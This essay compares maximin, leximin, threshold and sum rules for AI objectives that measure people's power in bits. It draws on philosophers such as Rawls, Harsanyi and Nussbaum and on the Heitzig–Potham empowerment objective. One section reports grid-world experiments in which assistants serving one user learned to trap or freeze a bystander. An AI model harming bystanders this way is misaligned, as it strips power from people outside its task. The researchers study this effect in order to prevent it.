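|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All tie | All tie | All tie |
| 2 | B and C tie | B and C tie | B and C tie |
| 3 | A and C tie | C | C |
| 4 | A | A | C |
| 5 | A | A | A |

At a threshold of 5 bits, every formula favours the policy that leaves the least powerful person with the least power, even though a higher threshold sounds more generous to her. She has one more bit under C, but two other people are below that threshold, and their shortfalls outweigh her gain.

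### What groups chose in the laboratory

Rawls expected people who did not know their own position to choose the highest possible minimum over a guaranteed one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested this in 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, Poland and the United States. The students considered four principles for distributing income:

1. Make the lowest income as high as possible, which is maximin.
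2. Make the average income as high as possible.
3. Make the average as high as possible once everyone has a guaranteed floor.
4. Make the average as high as possible while keeping the gap between richest and poorest within a limit.

Each student had to pass a test on the principles. In the basic version, students then made four practice choices, drew an income class at random after each, and received $1 for every $10,000 of the income they drew. The group then talked for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted the chosen principle and assigned the five incomes at random. Otherwise they picked a distribution at random. The groups did not know which distributions were available, so those that wanted a floor had to name a figure without knowing what it would cost.

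Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78% chose a floor, ten groups chose the highest average, and one chose maximin. Seven groups failed to agree in Poland, where the experimenters stopped discussion after five minutes. All 76 groups that needed unanimity and had no such time limit reached agreement.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried to make the worst outcome more frightening. They lowered the floors in the practice choices for some groups, and gave others a $40 credit from which they would lose money. Neither change made maximin popular, and attitudes to risk did not explain its unpopularity. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), an earlier report by the same researchers and Cheryl Eavey, found only one weak correlation between risk-taking and support for any principle. Students who were more willing to take risks liked maximin slightly more, the opposite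 of what aversion to risk would predict.

Groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The 61 floors that Frohlich and Oppenheimer analysed ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, though more than half were between $10,000 and $14,000. The average was about $11,000 in North America and nearly $20,000 in Poland. Members' general attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation, and adding location raised this to 57%. The researchers think that impartial reasoning produced the agreement on a floor and that bargaining between people with different values set its level.

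These results are fairly good evidence that people want insurance against disaster more than they want the highest possible minimum. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, had made the same distinction. People insure their houses because losing one without the money to replace it would be a calamity, but this gives them no reason to keep improving the worst outcome once it is tolerable.

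The evidence applies only partly to power. Many students opposed a higher floor because they thought it would weaken the incentive to work or take money from people who had earned it. Both concerns are weaker if an AI system produces most of the resources, and neither clearly applies to someone's ability to leave the house or contest a decision. The stakes were also small. In the sample problem the students studied, maximin raised the lowest income from $12,000 to $15,000, an increase worth 30 cents at the practice rate.

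### A floor that limits an assistant

A designer can also use a threshold to limit an AI system that otherwise does what its user wants. The system might help the user run a business or win an argument, provided that it pushes nobody below T. Some people may already be below T, so a workable rule must also prevent the system from reducing their power any further.

This kind of limit is less demanding than a duty to bring everyone up to the threshold. It doesn't help someone who starts with 0 bits, so a government or another AI system would have to supply the missing power. But it lets the user's assistant keep working for her instead of spending its time on strangers.

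Heitzig and Potham's permissibility condition, the limit on an assistant mentioned earlier, has no fixed threshold and instead compares the future with the present. In their notation, the system may take an action in state s only if

E[−2^(−L(s'))] ≥ −2^(−η P(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

Here s' is the next state, E is the expected value, and L is the long-term version of the score P. The discount factor γ_r is slightly below 1, and η sets how strongly the system penalizes uneven power over time.

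The condition is easier to read if η and the separate parameter for risk are both 1. Then 2^(−P) is the total penalty for people's lack of power. The left side is minus the expected sum of all future penalties, with later ones discounted, and the right side is minus what that sum would be if today's penalty continued forever. An action is therefore permissible if the expected future penalty, averaged over time with more weight on the near future, is no higher than today's.

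This protects only the aggregate. Suppose five people have 2 bits each. With ξ = 1, the total penalty is 5 × 1/4 = 1.25. An action that permanently raised four of them to 5 bits and cut the fifth to 0 would reduce the penalty to 4 × 1/32 + 1 = 1.125. The system could take that action, although the fifth person would go from four attainable goals to one and have no choice left. A floor of 2 bits for each person would forbid it.

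Later gains can also offset earlier losses. With γ_r = 0.99, the system could double the total penalty for ten time steps if the penalty then stayed about 11% below its present level forever. The condition would still be met even if a person lost control of her life during those ten steps.

Heitzig and Potham warn that if long-term power is required never to fall, or never to fall below its starting level, there might be no available action that satisfies the requirement. The permissibility condition can also be impossible to meet. If a flood is about to cut off a town, every action, including doing nothing, may leave people with less power than they have today. The system would then need a further rule, such as choosing the action that comes closest to meeting the condition.

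Designers could instead compare each action with what would happen if the system did nothing. Inaction would then always be permissible, even during the flood. Setting a separate floor for each person makes the conflict more likely, because a system that affects a billion people would have to satisfy a billion conditions at once.

The condition also has a technical gap. Heitzig and Potham's model of the world eventually reaches a final state, where the sum of future penalties stops, but the right side of the condition is calculated as if today's penalty continued forever. Read literally, the condition could allow an action because that action brings the final state closer. Designers could fix this by assuming that people's power in the final state lasts forever.

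### Where the threshold comes from

*On Inequality*, a review of Frankfurt's book of the same name, says that by "enough" he means enough to lead a life that it would be reasonable to regard as satisfying. Crisp sets the threshold at the point where a compassionate spectator would no longer be concerned, but someone would still have to choose a number to apply either definition.

The capability theorists Elizabeth Anderson and Martha Nussbaum offer more definite answers. Anderson argued in 1999 that people need whatever enables them to avoid oppression and take part in a democracy as equals. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, and wants everyone to reach a threshold in each. Her approach fits I_h poorly, because a person with 20 bits of power over entertainment and none over her medical care could still meet a single threshold. A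 designer who agrees with Nussbaum would have to measure power separately for each kind of goal.

Any threshold in bits also depends on how finely the system lists goals. If a more detailed list added 3 bits to everyone's score, the people with 0, 1 and 1 bits would have 3, 4 and 4 and would all pass a threshold of 2. Leximin's ranking would not change, but a threshold works only if the scale stays fixed.

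As AI systems become more powerful, a fixed threshold may become too low to matter much. If a typical person could attain a million goals, a guarantee of four would be easy to provide but would leave the least powerful far behind. On Anderson's view, the threshold should rise with what people need to take part as equals. Someone who cannot use the systems through which others work, vote and argue may be unable to take part as an equal, even if she has more options than her grandparents had. People may also need more power to contest decisions made with more powerful AI. On Crisp's view, the threshold should rise only if people would otherwise be badly off.

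If the threshold depends on other people's power, a system that minimises shortfalls could do so by making those people less powerful. Suppose the designers set the threshold 3 bits below the median. With powers of (2, 9, 9), the threshold is 6 and the first person is 4 bits short. The system could remove this shortfall by cutting the other two people to 5 bits each, which lowers the threshold to 2. To prevent this, people outside the system could fix the threshold for a set period and revise it themselves, or allow it to rise but never to fall.

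Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* proposes two thresholds, a static one based on an objective standard and a dynamic one based on relative fairness. An AI system could use the static threshold to protect people's ability to refuse, leave and complain, regardless of what others have. The dynamic threshold could change with the options that a society comes to treat as normal, and the static one could take priority when the two conflict.

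## How much one person's situation should decide

Maximin compares outcomes only by the situation of the least powerful person, however many other people a choice affects. Part of the case for such a strict rule comes from experiments in which AI assistants served one person and ignored everyone else.

### Assistants that serve one person

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of the paper on bystander disempowerment mentioned earlier, describes experiments in small grid worlds. Each world contains a simulated user, a simulated bystander, movable blocks and an assistant that does not know either person's goal. Each person scores by reaching a goal square, in some worlds after fetching a key, and they are not competing because both can stand on the square at once. The researchers trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment, estimated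 from how much her actions affect where she ends up.

In one world, the user starts in a corner and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push a block, which gave the user more freedom but trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another world, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander for four time steps, although its objective did not include him. When the researchers moved the key and the goals around the hallway world, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway.

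The current version of the paper defines the effect more exactly. An assistant disempowers a bystander if his expected empowerment over time is lower with that assistant than with a reference assistant. The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose an assistant takes four more of these actions than the reference assistant does, each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, and everything else it does differently raises it by at most one bit. He then loses at least one bit overall. This is little more than arithmetic, since he ends up worse off whenever his losses exceed his gains. The experiments have to show how often that happens.

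An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of randomly generated worlds. Both extremes come from worlds where the assistant could freeze him, with 27% for an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment and 96% for one that worked towards her goal. Knowing what the user wants therefore gives other people no protection, and in these worlds it made things worse for them.

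These rates do not predict what would happen in a home or a hospital. The program that generates the worlds starts the user next to blocks that can trap her, so she needs help from the beginning. Yang and colleagues also note that the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. Real buildings, queues and budgets have many bottlenecks, but nobody has measured how often assistants would exploit them.

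The researchers also tested an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In the 106 hallway variations where he had lost empowerment, an assistant with this objective raised his empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user reached her goal significantly less often than when the assistant served only her. In the one layout for which the paper reports the comparison, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

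Equal weighting is the sum rule for two people, and Yang and colleagues did not test maximin. Suppose that, in the hallway, pushing the block leaves the user with 3 bits of power and the bystander with 1, while stepping aside leaves them with 3 and 4. Both rules favour stepping aside. If pushing the block instead gives the user 9 bits, the sum rule favours pushing it, by 10 bits to 7, but maximin still favours stepping aside. No gain to the user could change that. Strict priority thus protects people from being pushed to the bottom for the sake of making others more powerful.

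### Where the protection runs out

Maximin protects the bystander only because nobody else in the example has less power. If the example also includes a neighbour who has 1 bit whatever the assistant does, the lowest power is 1 bit whether the bystander has 4 bits or 1. Maximin then gives the assistant no reason to leave the hallway clear.

A loss affects a maximin ranking only if it lowers the minimum. If one person has 1 bit of power, cutting another person's from 10 bits to 5 doesn't change the ranking, even though she goes from 1,024 attainable goals to 32. Nor would making the same cut to a million people. In a large population, somebody will almost always have very little power, so nearly everyone else could lose most of theirs without affecting the ranking. If nobody can help the person at the bottom, maximin gives no reason to choose between options that leave that person no worse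 off.

Leximin counts such a loss only if everyone with less power is exactly as well off as before. An AI system whose actions have many small side effects could often find a tiny gain for someone with less power, and the bystander would then be no safer than under maximin.

A strict rule therefore protects people well from losing power to those above them, but poorly from losing it to those below. Someone who fears that an AI system will serve the powerful at her expense has reason to want such a rule. Someone in the middle of the distribution has less reason to want it, because it lets the system take almost all the power she has beyond that of the people at the bottom.

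A designer who wants to protect every bystander needs something besides maximin, such as a separate floor for each person or a limit on how much anyone may lose.

### Harsanyi's case for counting everyone

John Harsanyi, who thought that parties behind a veil of ignorance should maximise average utility, argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one of his examples, a person in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job there or take a much better one in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires her to stay, however small the risk.

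In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi thinks that maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, because he is worse off, and that this is plainly wrong.

The flight example is about how one person should take risks. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls calls the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty and the maximin criterion of fair distribution "two very different things", and he gives reasons for the criterion that don't depend on the rule. A person can consistently board the plane and think society should put its worst-off members first.

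The patient example is about distribution, so this distinction does not resolve it. Rawls replied that he did not design the criterion for small decisions, such as how a doctor treats patients, and that other principles apply there. Harsanyi answered that basic moral principles should not change with the number of people involved, and that nobody could say where small cases end and large ones begin. An AI system makes the question of where to draw that line more pressing, because one objective could govern both a national health budget and the choice of which patient to see next.

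As Harsanyi describes it, however, the example does not work against leximin over power. Suppose a dead person's power counts as zero, and the healthy patient would have 12 bits after treatment and the cancer patient 1.2. Someone ends up with zero either way, so leximin compares the survivors' power and gives the drug to the healthy patient. The example works if neither patient will die soon. Suppose the drug would raise the healthy patient from 6 bits to 12 and the cancer patient from 1 bit to 1.2. Leximin now gives it to the cancer patient, who gains very little, so Harsanyi's complaint applies.

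His alternative also starts from a choice made in ignorance. Someone who does not know which of n people she will be, and who treats every position as equally likely, has an expected utility of

(1/n) Σ_h u_h

where u_h is the utility of being person h. She should choose the outcome with the highest average utility, which in a fixed population is also the one with the highest total. Each person's situation gets a weight of 1/n, so nobody counts for nothing and nobody decides the matter alone.

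This would be an argument for the sum rule if each extra bit of power added the same utility, but a person might value her second bit far more than her ninth. If the utility of having I bits is −2^(−ξI), average utility ranks outcomes exactly as the Heitzig–Potham objective does, and ξ measures how much power the chooser would give up to avoid a risk of having very little.

The choice of ξ makes a large difference to how someone would judge policies if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them. In the earlier policy A, people have 1, 9 and 9 bits, and in policy C they have 2, 3 and 3. If she cared only about average bits, she would value a random place in A as highly as 81 goals attainable for certain, and a random place in C as highly as about 6. With ξ = 1, she would value both at about 6 and very slightly prefer C. Maximin is the limit as ξ grows without bound, where she would refuse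 even a tiny additional chance of a lower position, whatever the gain.

Harsanyi's argument therefore supports adding up some measure of how well each person fares, but it does not show that the measure should be bits. It is the best defence of the sum rule, but only for someone who values every doubling of attainable goals equally.

Rawls would reject the equal chances themselves. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that this disagreement comes from different ideals rather than a technical dispute about decision theory. In his account, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi uses equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality, in which individual utilities are added into one total. If Moehler is right, a designer choosing between maximin and the sum rule has to decide whether people should count as separate parties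 who each need a reason to accept the outcome, or as contributors to a total. Finding out how a rational person takes risks would not settle that choice.

### One person against billions

The usual objection to worst-off-first rules is that they favor a trivial gain for the worst-off person over large gains for billions. This objection combines two complaints, and someone can accept one and reject the other. The first is that the rules give no weight to how many people gain, and the second is that they give no weight to how much each person gains.

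In a well-known case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man named Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. He is getting painful electric shocks, and the staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that a huge number of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many viewers there are. Many people agree, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

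Jones's case is good evidence against adding up small losses but weak evidence for leximin, because he has a great deal at stake. The two cases below separate these two issues. In each, an AI system can help either one person or eight billion others.

- Small gain for one: the least powerful person could rise from 1 bit to 1.001, or each of the others could rise from 3 bits to 10.
- Large gain for one: the least powerful person could rise from 0 bits to 3, or each of the others could rise from 9 bits to 9.01.

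| Rule | Small gain for one | Large gain for one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin and leximin | Help the one | Help the one |
| Sum rule | Help the others | Help the others |
| Heitzig–Potham objective, ξ = 1 | Help the others | Help the others |
| Help whoever has most to gain individually | Help the others | Help the one |

The rule in the last row compares the people affected one at a time and never adds up their gains. It avoids sacrificing billions of people's large gains for an improvement that nobody would notice, and it also gives Scanlon's answer about Jones. By this standard, worst-off-first rules get only the second case right, and the sum rule gets only the first. The sum rule fails in the second case because eight billion gains of 0.01 bits add up to 80 million bits, which outweighs one person's 3 bits. The Heitzig–Potham objective also gives Scanlon's answer in both cases once ξ is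 slightly above 3.

However, comparing people one at a time has a serious flaw for a system that makes many decisions. Suppose that 1,000 people have equal power and that the system can take 1,000 actions. Each action would give a different person 3 bits and take 0.01 bits from each of the other 999. Three bits is far more than anyone else would lose, so under the rule the system takes every action. Each person gains 3 bits once and loses 0.01 bits 999 times, ending up about 7 bits worse off.

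Leximin ranks whole distributions, so a series of improvements under it can never leave everyone worse off. In this example, it would rule out the first choice because that choice lowers the minimum. The sum rule would also rule it out, since the others would lose 9.99 bits in total.

For a system that acts constantly, this consistency is an advantage of leximin over a rule that looks fairer in any single case. But the sum rule and the Heitzig–Potham objective are equally consistent. The argument therefore supports ranking whole distributions, but not letting the least powerful person's smallest gain outweigh everything else.

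Strict priority is still weakest when it puts a trivial gain for the least powerful person ahead of large gains for others. A defender could plausibly say that such cases never arise with public goods such as vaccines, because whatever helps billions of people will usually help the least powerful person too. This defense is less plausible for an AI system that chooses among millions of detailed plans, since some will differ only slightly for the person at the bottom but greatly for other people.

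### When the lowest figure is an error

The examples so far have treated everyone's power as known, but a real system would have to estimate it. The lowest of many estimates is especially unreliable. Even if each estimate is right on average, the lowest is likely to be far too low.

Suppose everyone has exactly 9 bits of power, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 bit.

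| People | Average position of the lowest estimate | Apparent lowest power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations below the truth | 5.8 bits |
| 1 million | 4.9 standard deviations below the truth | 4.1 bits |
| 8 billion | 6.4 standard deviations below the truth | 2.6 bits |

Because of measurement error, a system that served all of humanity would estimate that someone with 512 attainable goals had about 6. Under maximin, it would then accept large losses to everyone else to help this person, who needs no help. A larger population would make the problem worse.

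If the errors change with each measurement, the system will keep prioritizing different people and waste much of its effort, but on roughly random people. If the errors last, as they would when the system misunderstands someone's circumstances, it will keep prioritizing the same person by mistake until her estimated power rises above the next lowest estimate.

Errors also hide the people who do need help. Suppose one person really has 6 bits and everyone else has 9, so she can attain an eighth as many goals as each of them. With the same measurement error, she has the lowest estimate about 41% of the time in a group of 1,000. In a group of a million, she has it less than 4% of the time, so strict priority nearly always gives all the weight to the wrong person.

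This problem is small in the grid experiments because they involve only two people. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating people who move at random. This also produces some error, but the lower of two equally good estimates is on average only 0.56 standard deviations too low.

A softer rule is less sensitive to such mistakes. If the system underestimates one person's power by 3.2 bits, the Heitzig–Potham objective at ξ = 1 gives her about 9 times the weight she should have, which matters little among 1,000 people. At ξ = 10, it gives her about 4 billion times that weight, and the objective behaves much like maximin. A designer who raises ξ to keep large groups from outweighing individuals therefore needs much more accurate measurements.

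Heitzig and Potham add a different safeguard. Their system chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is an action's long-term score in bits and β_r sets how strongly the system favours high scores. An action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely to be chosen when β_r = 1, and 32 times as likely when β_r = 5. Some actions may only seem to empower people, because the model has errors or the measure misses some aspect of power, and choosing at random keeps one mistaken score from fully determining what the system does. This would not fix maximin, because every score would still depend on the person whose power the system had underestimated most.

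#### Shrinking the estimates

Statisticians often correct noisy estimates by pulling them towards the average, a method called shrinkage. If true power has variance τ² across people, and the error in measuring one person's power has variance σ², the system keeps a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the gap between her estimate and the average. A very noisy estimate therefore moves most of the way to the average.

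If everyone's estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage moves all the estimates toward the mean by the same proportion and keeps them in the same order, so maximin and leximin still give priority to the same person. Shrinkage can change who gets priority only when some people's estimates are noisier than others'.

Suppose the average is 9 bits and true power has a standard deviation of 1 bit. Ana's estimate is 5 bits with an error of 2, and Ben's is 6.5 bits with an error of 0.5. Shrinkage moves Ana's estimate to 8.2 bits and Ben's only to 7, so Ben now has priority. This is reasonable if Ana is a typical member of the population. But a system may know least about people with no internet connection, no bank account or no common language with its designers, who may well have less power than average. Pulling their estimates towards the average would then hide the disadvantage that the rule should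 detect. A designer could instead pull them towards the average for people in similar circumstances, if she had good data on those people.

#### Averaging over the lowest few per cent

The system could also rank outcomes by the average power of, say, the lowest 5% of people. Financial firms measure risk in a similar way, by averaging the worst few per cent of possible losses. If everyone has the same true power and the errors in estimating it are normally distributed, the average of the lowest 5% of estimates is about 2.1 standard deviations too low, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

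The table returns to the person with 6 bits among people who have 9.

| What the system looks at | Chance it includes her, among 1,000 | Chance it includes her, among 1 million | Her share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest estimate | 41% | Under 4% | All of it |
| The lowest 1% | About 75% | About 75% | 1/10 among 1,000, 1/10,000 among 1 million |
| The lowest 5% | About 91% | About 91% | 1/50 among 1,000, 1/50,000 among 1 million |

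Averaging over the lowest 5% makes the system much more likely to take a person with very little power into account, but it also gives her situation much less weight. In a world of eight billion, the lowest 5% are 400 million people, and small gains to many of them could outweigh the loss of everything she has. Within that group, the rule is the same as the sum rule, so inequality among them doesn't affect the result.

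This is a good compromise if the main worry is that an AI system will neglect a large disadvantaged minority, but not if the worry is that it will sacrifice individuals. A floor for each person could protect individuals, but the system would have to measure every person against that floor and would face the same errors.

Measuring again would reduce the errors with little extra work. The system could estimate everyone's power roughly, then measure the lowest 1% with a separate, more careful method. Someone who was in that group only because of a bad estimate would usually drop out. The person with 6 bits would have about a 75% chance of reaching the second stage, where a precise measurement would identify her. Hospitals do the same when they follow a cheap screening test with an accurate one. The second method has to make different mistakes from the first, because otherwise it would confirm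 the first method's errors instead of correcting them.

#### Comparing groups

Rawls compared social positions rather than individuals. Shenoy and Martin also do this in their formal treatment of his difference principle. They divide society into economic classes and rank outcomes by the welfare of each class's representative member, starting with the worst-off class.

Groups are much easier to measure accurately than individuals. Averaging 10,000 estimates with independent errors of 1 bit each reduces the error to 0.01 bits. If a million people were split into 100 such groups with equal true power, the lowest group average would be about 0.025 bits too low, compared with 4.9 bits for the lowest individual estimate. Maximin over groups would therefore rarely act on measurement error.

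A group average can hide a large loss by one person. If one person in a group of 10,000 falls from 9 bits to 0, the average falls by 0.0009 bits, which is well within the error. The result also depends on which groups the analyst chooses. Grouping by region could hide the position of disabled people, who live in every region, and grouping by income could hide the position of someone whose family controls her money. Smaller groups reveal more, but their averages are noisier.

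Averaging also does not correct errors that a whole group shares. If the system overestimates how well people can use a service that is not in their first language, it will overestimate the power of every such person, and sampling more of them will not help. Heitzig and Potham similarly warn that choices about the world model and the goals could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave.

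## People whose power cannot be raised

Suppose one person is permanently unconscious and has 0 bits of power whatever an AI system does. The lowest power is then 0 under every policy, so maximin ranks all policies equally, including one that takes away everyone else's options. This is called a floor effect, and better measurement doesn't fix it because the figure of 0 is correct.

Leximin can still rank outcomes in this case. The unconscious person has 0 bits in every outcome, so leximin compares them by the power of the next least powerful person. But it does this only if the tie is exact. If a treatment could raise her power by a thousandth of a bit, leximin would favour it even if it left everyone else with only a thousandth of a bit too.

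The formula for individual power can also show an increase in power where there is none. Heitzig and Potham count a goal as attained when its condition comes true, whether or not the person helped bring it about. Suppose an unconscious patient has two listed goals, white walls and blue walls, and her walls are white. Her score is 0 bits if they stay white. If the system is about to paint them blue, both goals come true in turn and her score rises to about 1 bit (with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2). Leximin would then put repainting her room ahead of helping anyone with more power. The rest of this section assumes designers have corrected this fault.

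### Needs without a limit

Doctors can often do slightly more for a very ill patient, however much they have already spent. Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique of Martha Nussbaum's capability theory, calls this the problem of insatiable entitlements. He quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who warned of procedures that keep people barely alive at a cost that would reduce the rest of the population to poverty. The legal scholar Charles Fried added that society could always spend more on research into treatments that do not yet exist. In Stein's own example, if babies who will die within a month of birth count as the worst off, applying maximin to welfare would require spending a million dollars to give one of them an extra minute of life.

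Fried's point about research matters most for an advanced AI system. Some experiment will nearly always have a tiny chance of restoring an unconscious person's abilities, which is enough to raise her measured power slightly. The exact ties that leximin needs would therefore be rare.

Widerquist argued that thresholds have the same weakness if people below them get absolute priority. Stein makes a similar objection to Nussbaum's theory, which asks society to bring people who cannot reach a threshold as close to it as possible. He also objects that she gives no rule for choosing among people below the threshold. In his example, one person will die 40 years short of a normal lifespan but could gain 20 years, and another will die 50 years short but could gain 5. Leximin over years of life would help the second person, although the first could gain four times as much.

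Stein notes that Nussbaum's practical advice is more moderate than her theory. She supports costly individual help for disabled children in rich countries, but in poor countries she puts universal primary education first. The Heitzig–Potham objective produces a similar pattern without any change of threshold. Suppose a system can either raise one woman's power from 0 bits to 1 or raise thirty other people's power by 2 bits each. At ξ = 1, it helps the thirty if they start at 2 bits, because that reduces the total penalty by 5.6, while helping her would reduce it by only 0.5. If they start at 8 bits, helping them would reduce it by only 0.09, so the system helps her.

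A large ξ brings the original problem back. If the choice is between raising eight people from 3 bits to 4 and raising one person at 0 by a thousandth of a bit, the objective easily favours the eight at ξ = 1 but favours the one at ξ = 4. Designers might well want a value that high, because even ξ = 4 only keeps the loss of a person's last bit from being outweighed by the gains of up to 15 others who start at the same level.

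### A weaker incentive to help everyone else

The Heitzig–Potham objective still gives guidance when someone's power is fixed. By the independence axiom, that person does not affect which of two present outcomes ranks higher, but she can affect the size of the gap between them, which influences what the system does.

Suppose eight people have 3 bits each and an action would raise them all to 4. At ξ = 1, the total penalty falls from 8 × 1/8 = 1 to 8 × 1/16 = 0.5, so P rises by 1 bit. Now add a ninth person who stays at 0 bits. Her penalty is 1, so the total falls from 2 to 1.5, and P rises by log2(2/1.5), or 0.415 bits.

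The gap matters because the system chooses partly at random, and each extra bit of long-term score, Q, multiplies an action's odds by 2^β_r. The table shows how likely the system is to help the eight people if its only alternative is to do nothing. These probabilities hold if the results last and η and the risk parameter are both 1, which makes the two actions differ by as much in Q as in P.

| Who else the system counts | Gain in P (bits) | Chance of helping, β_r = 1 | Chance of helping, β_r = 5 |
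|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 67% | 97% |
| One person at 0 bits | 0.415 | 57% | 81% |
| Ten people at 0 bits | 0.067 | 51% | 56% |
| One person at −3 bits | 0.082 | 51% | 57% |

The last row can arise in the 2025 version of the proposal, where power can be negative. If chance alone decides which of eight equally likely goals comes true, a person has −3 bits of power and a penalty of 8. If none of her goals could ever come true, her penalty would be infinite and no action could improve P, so the floor effect would be as complete as under maximin. Heitzig and Potham rule this out by requiring that every possible course of events fulfil at least one goal. In the 2026 version, power never falls below 0, so nobody's penalty exceeds 1.

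People whom an action doesn't affect weaken the incentive too, even if other actions could help them. Eight bystanders who stay at 3 bits have the same effect as one person who stays at 0, and in a population of billions, an action that helps eight people barely changes P. Raising β_r from 5 to about 12 would restore the 97% chance with one person stuck at 0, but overrating an action by one bit would then multiply the odds of choosing it by 4,096 instead of 32.

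A better solution is to leave unaffected people out of each calculation. This restores the full gain of 1 bit and keeps the ranking of present outcomes the same, but it can change the ranking of long-term plans unless η is 1. Suppose a steady plan gives Ana 1.5 bits in each of two periods, and an uneven plan gives her 3 bits in the first and 1 in the second. With ξ = 1, η = 2 and no discounting, the system ranks the steady plan higher if it counts only Ana, but ranks the uneven plan higher if it also counts someone who stays at 0 bits under both plans.

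### Maximising the smallest improvement

Designers could try to avoid the floor effect by comparing how much power each person gains relative to today, rather than how much each person ends up with. The system would then make the smallest gain as large as possible.

Maximizing the smallest gain in power doesn't work when someone can't gain any. Her gain is always 0, so no policy can score higher than 0, and doing nothing ties with giving everyone else three more bits. Leximin would break the tie by comparing the next smallest gain. But if she could gain even a thousandth of a bit, that would take priority over everyone else's larger gains.

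The rule also protects existing advantages. Starting from powers of (1, 9, 9), it ranks doing nothing above moving to (4, 8.9, 9), because the second person would lose a tenth of a bit. It gives no priority to people who start with little, and it encourages everyone to gather power before the designers fix the starting point.

### Comparing people with their own potential

A system could instead compare each person's power with the most that any policy could give them. It could then prioritize the people with the smallest share of their maximum, or those furthest below it in bits.

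| Person | Power now (bits) | Achievable maximum (bits) | Share of maximum | Shortfall (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can help her | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Dana | 0 | 0.001 | 0% | 0.001 |
| Ana | 1.58 | 2 | 79% | 0.42 |
| Ben | 9 | 12 | 75% | 3 |

Comparing people by their shortfall from their maximum power removes both forms of the floor effect, because a person whom nobody can help has no shortfall and Dana's is tiny. Comparing them by the share of their maximum that they have removes only the first form, and only if designers treat 0 out of 0 as a full share. Dana has 0% of her maximum, so she still gets priority over everyone else although she could gain almost nothing.

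Both versions give Ben priority over Ana, even though he can attain 512 goals and she can attain only 3. They neglect people with low potential, who are often the people a worst-off-first rule should help.

Designers would also have to decide what "achievable" means. Decades of research might give almost anyone a high maximum if cost were ignored, but any limit on cost would determine who counts as having reached their potential. Stein considers changing Nussbaum's theory in a similar way, by lowering a person's threshold when moving them closer to it would cost too much for the gain. He thinks this would improve the theory, but describes it as a roundabout way to bring in the utilitarian principle of helping whoever benefits most.

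Nussbaum refuses to lower thresholds for disabled people. In a passage from *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Stein quotes, she calls lowering them "an easy way of getting off the hook", because it assumes from the start that society cannot or should not meet a difficult and expensive goal. Her nephew Arthur, for example, who has Asperger syndrome, struggled for years in state schools, even with a special monitor. The state then paid for a specialised private school, where he made rapid progress and found friends. A system that estimated his potential from his years in state schools could have put it close to the level he had already reached.

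Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, has a severe intellectual disability. She made wonderful progress in her first five months in a programme for children with developmental delays, but her improvements became smaller over several years. Her early results were too encouraging, while the other child's were too discouraging. An AI system might predict progress better than a school can, but it would have the least evidence about people who had not yet been offered much help.

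The measure also rewards a system for reducing people's potential. If someone has 2 bits of power and treatment could give her 8, she has a shortfall of 6. If the system delays treatment until her injury is permanent, her maximum falls to 2 and the shortfall disappears. Fixing each person's maximum in advance would prevent this, but the system would then ignore any new treatment that could raise that maximum.

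### Leaving people out

The simplest remedy is to exclude people whose power nobody can raise, so that maximin works again for everyone else. Rawls did something similar in proposing to "put aside for the time being" permanent disabilities that prevent people from being cooperating members of society. According to *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, Nussbaum takes this to mean that people with cognitive disabilities would not be considered until the legislative stage, after the parties have chosen the basic principles.

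The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* reports that political philosophers and disability scholars see disability as a serious challenge to theories based on hypothetical agreement, mutual advantage or reciprocity. In *Disability and the Social Contract*, Silvers and Stein (2007; a different Stein) argue that ending the exclusion of disabled people requires an alternative to the assumption that people cooperate mainly for their own benefit. An AI system does not need that assumption because it serves people whether or not they contribute anything in return. Its designers therefore cannot justify leaving someone out because she gives nothing back.

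Another argument for exclusion concerns justification. Stark (2009), in *Respecting Human Dignity*, describes a conflict between two liberal ideas: that political principles must be justifiable to everyone subject to them, and that society owes justice even to people who cannot understand a justification. Nussbaum drops the social contract and relies instead on the idea that people with different world views could all endorse her list of capabilities. Stark replies that this does not make the list justifiable to all, and that it includes people with severe cognitive impairments no better than a contract does. If Stark is right, replacing Rawls's primary goods with a measure of capability or power would not be enough to include them.

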